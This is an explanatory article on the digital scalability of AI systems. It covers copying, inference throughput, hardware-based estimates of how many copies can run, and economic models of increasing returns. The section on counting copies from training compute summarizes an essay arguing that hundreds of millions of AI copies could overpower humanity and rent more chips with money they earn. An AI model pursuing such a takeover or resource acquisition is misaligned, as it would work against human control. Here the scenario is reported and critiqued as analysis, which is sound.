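# The digital scalability of AI systems and its economic impact

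## What digital scalability means and how it differs from intelligence

Digital scalability is the ability to get more work out of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by running more copies of it, or by running them faster or for longer, without changing the model itself. It is separate from the model's intelligence. A company that rents twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of its model the same day, but this adds nothing to what the model has learned. The value of the extra copies depends considerably on the type of work.

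### Training once, running many times

These models are mostly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer first trains the network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights until it predicts the text well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The developer then trains the model further on selected examples and tasks, and freezes the weights. The finished model is in effect a very large file of numbers containing everything it learned, so anyone who copies the file copies all the model's skills.

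Running a trained model is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are a little shorter than a word on average. It uses all the tokens so far to calculate which ones could plausibly come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A longer answer therefore takes more computing, and the number of tokens roughly measures how much inference a task has used. Many current models write out pages of reasoning before they answer, and those tokens also cost money.

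A copy is one running session of a model. One group of chips holding one set of weights can serve many sessions at once, so a thousand copies do not need a thousand sets of weights. The sessions differ only in the text each is processing. An agent is a copy that acts over many steps with tools. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, continuing for hours if someone pays for the computing.

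Training a model costs far more than running one more copy of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, wrote in 2025 that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. It calls this property "train-once-deploy-many". A developer can justify spending far more on one model than any society could spend on educating one person, because the training improves every copy.

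### Copying, numbers and speed

Cheap copying is the feature of digital systems with the least precedent in human work. A hospital that needs another surgeon has to wait for someone to complete years of training, even if it has already trained one. A new copy of a trained model has the same abilities as the original from the start. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that operators can copy a digital system's memory state as well as its code. An operator can save an agent halfway through a job, including everything it has read so far, and start fifty more from that point.

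Copies can also work at the same time. A thousand copies of a model can audit a thousand sets of books in one night, while an accountant has to audit them one after another. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, calls the number of copies an inadequate measure of effective capability. Useful work may depend on local information, tools and permissions that do not come with the weights, coordination among the copies may be unreliable, and copies of one model may share its weaknesses. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of invoice, all thousand copies will tend to misread it, so a second opinion from a copy is less useful than one from a colleague with a different education.

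AI systems can also work faster and for longer than people. A lawyer reads a case file page by page and goes home in the evening. Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and a copy can keep working through the night. Operators can often speed up a copy by running it on better hardware, which nobody can do for a lawyer.

Running one copy of an AI system faster can speed up some jobs that running more copies cannot. Ten copies can write ten unrelated letters in the time one copy needs for one letter, and a single copy running ten times as fast could do the same. But if every step of a job depends on the step before, only one of the ten copies can work at a time, while the fast copy still finishes in a tenth of the time.

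### Where the distinction comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three forms that a greater-than-human intellect might take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, summarizes them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its owner can improve it by adding more of them or by organizing them better.
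- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, and need not be any faster at the rest.

Digital scalability covers speed and collective size, while intelligence in the everyday sense is closer to quality. Bostrom thought that speed, collective and quality superintelligence suited different tasks but would eventually be able to do the same things, since any of them could build the others.

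Bostrom also listed ten advantages of digital minds over brains, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Some of them fit today's models better than others. Duplication works much as Bostrom described. Software can run in as many exact copies as the hardware will hold, whereas a human child starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. The comparison of raw speed, 200 cycles a second for a neuron against two billion for a processor, is a poor guide to language models, because a large model performs billions of arithmetic operations for each token. Bostrom also imagined a billion copies synchronizing their memories every hour, but current models do not do this by themselves. Their weights stay frozen, so other copies don't learn what one copy works out in a session unless someone passes it on as text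 or uses it in later training.

Holden Karnofsky's essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) discussed the economics of hypothetical simulated people rather than language models. Such people could copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, then keep and copy the most successful version. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applied the idea to the successors of today's models and argued that the collective advantages of AI "have nothing to do with raw IQ", though he was only 25% sure of the resulting picture of the firm. Genewein and colleagues write more cautiously that running more instances of a system does not make any one of them more intelligent, but could be enough to run large organizations of digital workers that are collectively much more capable. Whether it would be enough depends on how well such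 organizations work, which they treat as an open question.

### Measuring raw intelligence

Assessing what scalability adds to raw intelligence first requires a way to measure raw intelligence. A workable definition is how well a model performs a task with a small, fixed amount of inference, such as one attempt and a few thousand tokens. An exam with a short time limit measures people in a similar way.

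The economist Tom Cunningham gives the formal version in a note for METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI agents. Let *s*(*x*) be the score an agent reaches when it spends *x* on a task, where *x* is measured in dollars, tokens or time. Most published test results give only *s*(*x̄*), the score at one fixed level of spending, *x̄*. When *x̄* is small, this score is raw intelligence in the sense just given. The gain from letting the agent work longer is *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x̄*) for some *x* larger than *x̄*.

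The single number is enough if the curve flattens early, but it can mislead if the curve keeps rising. In an invented example, model A scores 50% with 100,000 tokens per task and 52% with ten million, while model B scores 40% and 70%. A has more raw intelligence by the definition, but B is the better choice for anyone who can afford the tokens. The choice of *x̄* is also a convention, and setting it at ten million tokens would reverse the ranking. METR's note therefore describes other measures, such as the spending an agent needs to reach a given score, or the extra score from each further increase in spending.

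Letting a model use more tokens improves its scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge across many fields, raising it from 64,000 to five million added 11.9. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. The FrontierMath gain was measured on only twelve problems and varied widely between models, so its exact size means little, but the contrast with HealthBench is harder to dismiss.

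### Why scale and intelligence do not separate cleanly

McFadyen and colleagues observed inference scaling on the mathematics problems. Inference scaling means using more inference on one task, through longer reasoning, more attempts or more agents, to get a better result without changing the model's weights. To a customer who sees only the answers, a weaker model that uses a lot of inference may look just like a stronger model that uses little.

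Some of the gain may come from outside the model. In the same experiment, scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved by 15.5 points when the model received feedback from the software on whether each submission was correct, and by 8.3 points when it did not. Extra attempts are more useful when a verifier can identify the correct one. A verifier is anything that checks answers in this way, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human reviewer.

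Better models also tend to make better use of a large token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that when both had plenty of tokens, newer models solved harder problems than older ones, and solved them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early while the later ones generally kept improving. The benefit of scale therefore depends on the model, so one cannot isolate intelligence by subtracting a fixed amount from a score.

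Training further blurs the distinction between scalability and intelligence, because it can turn the results of heavy inference into better weights. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts. A developer can run the hundred attempts and train the model on the successful one, and the next version may solve similar problems on the first try. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does this systematically. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code with tests, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The method needs many cheap copies of the model to produce the attempts, and it results in a model with more raw intelligence.

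Developers can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, and Epoch AI lists techniques for doing so while holding performance constant. Training a small model on the outputs of a larger one takes more training compute but reduces the compute needed for each answer. Developers can also train a model less and make up for it by sampling many answers and keeping the best, which uses more compute per answer. These tradeoffs work only over a limited range, often a few powers of ten. Within that range, developers choose, partly for business reasons, how much of a system's ability comes from its weights and how much from the compute used at inference.

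All this makes it hard to tell how much each factor contributed to recent progress. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose essays *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* introduces, argues that most of the recent gains in AI reasoning come from using much more computing each time a model runs. He thinks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs productively, so users must keep paying for those outputs to get the benefit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. This is a good reason to doubt that the burden will last, but it doesn't show how much of the original gain came from longer outputs. Rising token counts don't show this either, because models now take on bigger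 jobs, which use more tokens even if the model uses no more for each hour of human work it replaces.

### What different kinds of evidence can isolate

An experimenter can come closest to separating digital scalability from intelligence. They can keep the model's weights fixed, vary the number of attempts, the length of the reasoning or the number of agents, and attribute the difference in score to that change. However, the tasks must have checkable answers, and the result depends partly on the test set-up. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat curve in their data may reflect their protocol rather than a limit of the model. In RLVR experiments, training changes the weights by design, so the informative comparison is between the model before and after training, with the same amount of inference.

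An engineer can use a chip's memory and speed to estimate how many copies of an AI system a data center could run and how fast they would run. These estimates don't cover whether anyone has useful work for the copies.

Epoch AI argues that AI brings increasing returns, meaning that output more than doubles when all inputs double. The argument assumes that twice as many copies produce twice as much output, and that there is a workable tradeoff between training and inference. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but the first is an empirical claim that cannot be tested with algebra.

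Case reports, such as those on the large AI runs behind the mathematical proofs of 2026, show that a result is possible. Readers can't tell how much the scale of the run contributed unless someone also ran the same model on the same problem at a small scale. Market prices show what buyers will pay for AI work and for faster AI work, but they depend on competition and chip costs as well as model quality.

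Field data from firms and national statistics come closest to answering what most people want to know, but they are the worst evidence for separating the effects of scale from those of intelligence. A firm that multiplied its use of AI over the past year probably also switched to better models, and may have reorganized its work around them. Unless it kept using an old model and ran more of it, we cannot tell from its accounts which change raised output.

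## Calculations from hardware: how many copies can run, and how fast

The number of copies a data center can run and the speed of each depend mainly on how many arithmetic operations its chips perform per second and how quickly they read numbers from memory. Manufacturers publish both figures, so anyone who knows a model's size can estimate how much text the chips could produce with it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) makes this estimate for about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

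### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. For each token, they compute numbers called keys and values, which later tokens will need, and store them in memory in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before.

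Prefill puts thousands of tokens through the model in one pass, so the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights from memory. Decode is the opposite. To produce a single token the chips have to read the weights and that conversation's KV cache, and then they do very little arithmetic with each number. Most of the time the arithmetic units are waiting for memory. Epoch AI approximates the time for either stage as the longer of the two jobs:

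time = max(time to compute, time to move data)

Its example is Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The model has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The rack reads its memory at 576 terabytes per second, so reading every weight once takes 0.87 milliseconds. If each decode step reads all the weights, decode cannot run at more than about 1,150 steps per second, and faster arithmetic would not raise this limit.

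### Batching, and the trade between speed and throughput

In this simple version of the calculation, the rack takes the same 0.87 milliseconds whether it serves one user or hundreds, because it can use each weight it fetches from memory for every conversation in progress before fetching the next. Engineers call this batching. Since hundreds or thousands of copies share each reading of the weights, each copy can cost little to run even though a large model needs dozens of chips.

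The calculation understates how fast a rack could run for a single user. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, so the rack could skip reading most of them. With more than about a hundred users, their tokens together need nearly all the weights.

For each extra user, the rack has to read only one more KV cache. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, that is roughly 280 megabytes, which takes half a microsecond to read. Each user also adds arithmetic, which eventually becomes the limit. This happens at about 870 users if, as Epoch AI assumes, the rack processes new prompts on arithmetic units that decode would leave idle. The table applies Epoch AI's formulas to requests with 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer, before any allowance for inefficiency.

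| Users sharing the rack | Time per step | Output speed of each copy | Throughput of the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 ms | 1,090 tokens/s | 109,000 tokens/s |
| 400 | 1.07 ms | 940 tokens/s | 375,000 tokens/s |
| 870 | 1.30 ms | 770 tokens/s | 667,000 tokens/s |
| 2,000 | 3.0 ms | 330 tokens/s | 667,000 tokens/s |
| 4,000 | 6.0 ms | 170 tokens/s | 667,000 tokens/s |

As the number of users rises from 100 to 870, total throughput increases sixfold and each copy loses less than a third of its speed. Beyond 870 users, total throughput stops rising, so each new user slows down every copy. An operator can therefore run a few fast copies or many slow ones on the same rack, but running a few fast copies leaves much of the rack's capacity unused, which is one reason fast service costs more.

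Speculative decoding eases the trade-off between how many copies run and how fast each one runs. A small, quick "draft" model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses that match what it would have written, so one reading of its weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations triple decode throughput at a given number of users. The technique does not speed up prefill, so total throughput rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. It also stops helping once arithmetic is the limit, because checking guesses uses arithmetic.

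Long conversations are harder to serve. Batching lets many conversations share each read of the model's weights, but each conversation has its own KV cache, which must be read separately. At 128,000 tokens the cache grows to about 4.5 gigabytes, so reading about 110 such caches moves as much data as reading the whole model. The caches also have to fit in memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a test by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on many kinds of hardware. In the runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. NVIDIA's B300 chips handled 384 sessions at once and could still read 91% of the earlier context from their fast memory. The B200, which has less of that memory, handled 196 sessions and could read only 73% from it, so it relied more on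 slower memory.

Real copies are much slower than those in the table. Epoch AI fitted its model to measured results and found that chips achieve about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and that communication and other overheads add 5 milliseconds to every step. In spot checks of commercial services in spring 2026, it found that Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 generated about 35 tokens per second, Claude Opus 4.7 40 to 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 to 60. Even 35 tokens per second, or 2,100 per minute, is far faster than anyone types.

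The user also has to wait for the first token while the chips process the prompt. Quilici and colleagues found that some set-ups reached very high throughput at a decent output speed only with a much longer wait before the answer began. This delay may not matter to someone who has left an agent running overnight.

### How many copies the world's chips could run

By the end of 2025 NVIDIA had sold about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million of the later GB300, both from its Blackwell generation. Epoch AI estimated how much text they could produce if all of them served Kimi K2.6. Dividing by 35 tokens per second turns its figures into numbers of copies:

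| Prompt length (each answer has 1,000 tokens) | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens/s | Copies per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 14 million | 4 |

The fortyfold range comes entirely from the length of the text that each copy has to keep in its context. The top row describes something like a chat or a short question about a document. An agent far into a programming job is closer to the bottom row, so 570 million is not the number of AI programmers that could run at once.

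The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Every chip is installed and runs inference all the time, with none reserved for training.
- The count leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, and NVIDIA's older ones.
- All the copies are Kimi K2.6. It scores 152 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, close to GPT-5 from August 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
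- The weights take up four bits each and the values in the KV cache eight. Higher precision would mean more data to read.
- Speculative decoding works as well as in the best current implementations.
- Every request is a single turn, so the chips process the whole prompt from the beginning.

The last assumption probably makes the bottom row too low for agents. An agent sends nearly the same text at every step, with a little added at the end, so the chips can reuse the cache from the step before. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* gives an illustrative request in which 234,900 tokens come from the cache, the chips process only 1,600 new ones and the model writes 390. Reuse on that scale removes most of the prefill, but the chips still have to store the cache and read it at every step.

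If the question is about the best AI available, the assumption about the model shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. Leading developers keep the sizes of their models secret, so Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models. A model of that size would need to read nearly three times as much data per full pass through its weights as Kimi K2.6.

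How well the formulas fit real hardware is also somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI calibrated them on 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, which lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from more than 600,000 tokens per second to 400,000. Before calibration, the formulas overestimated the measured results by five times on average. They were more accurate at high throughput, but even the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the full-rack estimates extrapolate beyond the data.

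In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) made a newer, longer-range estimate from the projected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. They found that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run.

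Li and Bye then compared working hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so one agent that never stops supplies the hours of roughly four people. The top-tier agents would therefore match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye did not adjust for differences in speed or quality. They also assumed that data centers will be ready for the chips, though they warn that this may not happen on time.

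### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI has published several growth rates that appear to conflict.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3× | average since 2022 |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | average since 2024 |
| Total computing power | 2.6× | one year, published November 2026 |
| Tokens the world could produce with one fixed model | 3.4× | projection, May 2026 |
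| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× | one year, published November 2026 |

In May, Epoch AI estimated that computing power was growing 3.4 times a year and memory bandwidth 4.1 times. Inference needs both, so the slower-growing one limits growth in the long run. The token projection therefore uses 3.4, which is close to Epoch AI's average since 2022. That average includes the exceptional year of 2023. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power of new chips grew about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a figure for the latest year alone would be lower than the average.

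The 4.6× growth in inference capacity has a different explanation. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with the Inference Performance Index, a new way of rating chips. Buyers usually compare chips by arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). The index, which Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Agents with long contexts depend heavily on both, so a new chip can be much better at running agents than its arithmetic speed suggests.

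The 4.6 figure is more relevant to the number of agents the world can run, but it covers only one year. Part of it probably reflects the move from older servers to racks like the GB200, and the next change of hardware may bring a smaller gain. A GB300 rack has about 50% more arithmetic speed and memory capacity than a GB200 rack, but the same memory bandwidth.

### Agents per megawatt

Many data centers are short of electricity, so operators want to know how many agents they can run on the power they have. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, introduced a measure of this, agents per megawatt, in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The firm recorded coding agents fixing problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 turns and more than 100,000 tokens. It replays these sessions on the hardware under test, adding agents until the service becomes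 too slow, then searches for the exact number at which this happens.

Customers differ in what they consider too slow, so the firm tests at several speeds. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the targets at launch were 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second, and three quarters of requests had to reach the target. In 95% of cases, the first token also had to arrive within ten, five and three seconds respectively. Every system can run more agents at 20 tokens per second than at 180. This is the same trade-off between speed and throughput, measured on working hardware. For gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model, the planned targets go up to 2,000 tokens per second.

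NVIDIA reports that in the first results, its GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its previous generation, Hopper. Some of that gain may come from tuning rather than from the chips. NVIDIA supplied the software settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis put together its own for the Hopper chip and cautioned that a vendor might get more out of it. Settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro were improving almost daily at the time. As engineers find better settings, a data center can also run more copies on the chips it already has.

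The megawatts in this measure cover only the AI chips and their memory. A data center also has to power ordinary processors, networking and cooling, so it will run fewer agents per megawatt of its total supply. Artificial Analysis has since changed its main result to total throughput per megawatt, per chip and per dollar of rental, according to its current *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. That total includes input tokens, even those read from the cache, so the new figures are not comparable with Epoch AI's figures, which count only output tokens.

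### Counting copies from training compute

Another calculation divides the computation used to train a model by the computation needed to run one copy. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, uses this calculation to argue that AI systems no more intelligent than people could still overpower humanity because there would be so many of them.

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on the computing needed for human-level AI. He supposed that such a system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for a year, more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel. The copies could then earn money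 to rent more chips.

The same sum works for a model of roughly today's size. If *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *f* the FLOP needed per token and *v* the output speed in tokens per second, then

copy-years = *C* ÷ (*f* × *v* × 31.5 million)

where 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year. Epoch AI puts the training of xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run when it compiled the figure, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights for each token. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At 40 tokens per second the answer is about 2 million copy-years. If the training took three months, the same chips could run 8 million copies for the next three months.

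This is far below Karnofsky's 300 million, mainly because he imagined a training run 2,000 times larger. It is close to what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that developers could use their training resources to run millions of instances of a powerful model, which fits the size of the clusters projected for about 2027. He adds that each instance could work at 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world might limit its speed.

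The formula overestimates the number of copies because it counts only arithmetic. A GB200 rack has a peak speed of 720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the weights of Kimi K2.6 require about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so counting only arithmetic gives 11 million tokens per second. Epoch AI's estimate for short requests, which accounts for prompt reading and memory limits, is 400,000, about 28 times lower. The formula's error is smaller than that because chips also run below peak speed in training, but it is still large. The developer may also have rented the chips for training, in which case it would have to pay for them again to run the copies.

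A more basic objection is that the calculation assumes a copy does human-level work at an ordinary rate of output, but many models now do their best work only after long reasoning or repeated attempts. If the first human-level system needed 100 times the inference for each task, the developer could still run 2 million copies, but they would get through only as much work as 20,000 copies that needed no extra reasoning. That is comparable to the staff of a large company, which would make Karnofsky's scenario much less plausible.

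The usual reply is that such costs fall fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a fixed score on difficult benchmarks drops about five- to tenfold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold drop would take two to three years. The number of copies the original chips can run would recover more slowly, because some of the price drop comes from competition between sellers, which frees no computing power, and some from newer chips, which the original data center does not have. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that millions of human-level workers could run on the day training ends, but weaker against the idea that they could follow within several years.

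## Economic theory: why copying can give increasing returns

The owner of a data center can use some of its chips to train a better model instead of running more copies of the existing one. Each copy of the better model then gets more done. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI argued in March 2025 that this gives AI increasing returns, and they derived how large the effect should be.

### The derivation

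Suppose a company uses an amount of computing *T* to train a model and an amount *I* to run it, and write its output as *f*(*T*, *I*). The output could be lines of code of a certain quality. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions:

1. For a given model, output is proportional to inference, so *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*. Twice as many copies do twice as much work.
2. Training and inference can replace each other at a constant rate *c*. If the company divides training by *x* and multiplies inference by *x*ᶜ, output stays the same: *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*ᶜ).

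With *c* = 1, a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs ten times the inference to do the same work. Because the second assumption holds for every *x*, we can set *x* equal to *T*, which gives *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(1, *I* × *T*ᶜ). By the first assumption this equals *g*(1) × *I* × *T*ᶜ, and *g*(1) is just a constant. Therefore

output is proportional to *I* × *T*ᶜ

Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies output by 2 × 2ᶜ, which is 4 if *c* = 1 and about 2.8 if *c* = 0.5. Any *c* above zero gives increasing returns.

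Human economies get increasing returns from research, since twice as many people can do twice as much with existing technology and also improve it faster. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI has this source of growth and a second one, because a company can copy a trained model but not a trained person. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, compares a trained model's abilities to the results of research. Both have a large fixed cost and are non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others.

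### How much inference does training save?

The size of the effect depends on *c*. Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) estimates the trade-off between training and inference compute for several techniques, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists how far each technique can shift compute from one to the other. Dividing a technique's inference span by its training span gives a rough *c* for that technique.

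| Technique | Span in training (powers of ten) | Span in inference (powers of ten) | Implied *c* | Output when both double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3× |
| Tree search, as in game-playing programs | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 4× |
| Pruning (removing weights) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | about 4× |
| Many attempts, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 5.5× |
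| Many attempts, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 | 8× |

When *c* is high, a little extra training saves a lot of inference. Inference is then a poor substitute for training, because making up for a weak model takes many more attempts.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 powers of ten, but the ratio is about 14, which is closer to 1.2 powers of ten.

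Even 1.2 may be too high, because it is based on tokens, while the formula uses compute. As Toby Ord explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), developers who multiply training compute by ten typically make the model about three times larger, so each token takes about three times as much compute. Correcting for this turns the 14-fold saving in tokens into a roughly 4.5-fold saving in compute and lowers *c* to about 0.7. The correction is smaller if the developer used the extra training compute for more data instead of a larger model, as many now do. A *c* of 0.7 to 1.2 would still multiply output by 3.2 to 4.6 when both inputs double.

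The trade-off also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models released together, one trained with nine times as much computing as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Using a single *c* for the whole economy is therefore a considerable simplification.

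If the trade-off holds, it also determines how a developer should divide its chips between training and inference. Output is highest when the share for training is *c*/(1 + *c*), or half when *c* = 1. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference. It could provide the same service with 10 units for each, a fifth of the total. A lab that follows this rule and doubles its chips will double both training and inference, and in that case the formula gives increasing returns.

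### How far the trade has to reach

Extra inference compute cannot fully make up for replacing a large model with a tiny one, but Erdil and Besiroglu show that returns still increase if training and inference compute can be traded for each other only while the ratio *T*/*I* is between *k*₁ and *k*₂.

Suppose that *c* = 1 and the trade works when the ratio *T*/*I* is between 0.1 and 10. A company starts at the top of this band, with *T* = 10 and *I* = 1. It first cuts training to 1 and raises inference to 10, which leaves output unchanged and lowers the ratio to 0.1, the bottom of the band. It then runs a hundredth as many copies of the new model, so *I* falls to 0.1 and output falls to a hundredth. The company now uses a tenth of its original training and a tenth of its original inference, and the ratio is 10 again. Reversing these steps multiplies computing by ten and output by a hundred.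 The company can repeat the steps without leaving the band.

In general, each step divides training by some number *h* and multiplies inference by *h*ᶜ, so it divides the ratio by *h*¹⁺ᶜ. To go exactly from the top of the band to the bottom,

h = (k₂/k₁)^(1/(1+c))

which is 10 in the example. The article instead prints the exponent as 1 + *c*. That would make *h* 10,000 and take the ratio to one ten-millionth, far outside the band. This looks like a slip, and the rest of the proof works with the corrected value.

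A more serious limit is that any product takes some minimum amount of computing. A model, for example, needs at least about one arithmetic operation to write a token. If returns kept increasing forever, the computing per token would eventually fall below that minimum. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this and conclude only that returns increase for "some number of doublings".

The table above gives a rough idea of how many doublings are possible. A 10- to 1,000-fold increase in training is about three to ten doublings. The studies behind the table measured inference per task, and for a fixed kind of task, better training can reduce inference only until there is little left to cut. Combining techniques or moving on to harder tasks could extend the range.

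### Chips that make chips

To see what increasing returns would do to growth, Erdil and Besiroglu imagine an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and chips are the only capital. Let *K* be the number of chips, and let a fraction *q* of them train models while the rest run models that make more chips. Leaving out constants,

growth of *K* per unit of time = (1 − *q*) × *K* × *T*ᶜ

growth of *T* per unit of time = *q* × *K*

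If *T* stayed fixed, *K* would grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. But the chips also keep adding to *T*, which raises the output of every chip that runs a model, so each doubling comes sooner than the one before. In the case the article plots, *q* is one half, *c* is 1, and *K* and *T* both start at 1. Solving the equations for that case gives these times, in arbitrary units:

| Chips (*K*) | Time reached | Time since the last doubling |
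|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 2.64 | 0.21 |

The number of chips becomes infinite at time π, about 3.14. No real economy could do that, so the equations must fail before then.

Growth accelerates for any positive *c*, but less than the article suggests. *T* is the sum of all past training, so it grows by a smaller factor than *K*, the number of chips. In the long run *K* is proportional to *T*¹⁺ᶜ, so doubling *K* multiplies the growth rate by only 2^(c/(1+c)). The article's informal explanation is that *T* doubles whenever *K* does, which would multiply the growth rate by 2ᶜ. With *c* = 1, the correct factor is about 1.4 instead of 2.

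The example leaves out most of what could slow a real economy:

- **Depreciation.** The chips never wear out or become obsolete. Depreciation would subtract from the growth rate, which matters little once growth is fast but could stop it from ever getting started.
- **Falling prices.** The equations count chips, not what they are worth. When AI makes far more of one product, its price usually falls, so the value of output rises less than the quantity.
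- **Physical inputs.** Chips and models are enough to make more chips. A real chip factory also needs machines, materials, electricity and years of construction.
- **Limits to the trade.** Better training goes on saving inference forever. The ratio *T*/*I* also keeps falling in this example, from 2 at the start to 0.5 when *K* reaches 32, so it eventually leaves any fixed band. From then on, the result depends entirely on extra copies of a model always adding output in proportion.

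The example also assumes that all output goes back into making chips, so nobody consumes anything. It shows that copying and training together can produce accelerating growth when nothing else is scarce, but it gives no reason to expect a particular growth rate.

### The automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* applies similar reasoning to a single company whose workers and managers are all AI systems. Patel was only 25% sure of this picture. He developed the essay with Erdil and Besiroglu, so it is not independent support for their model.

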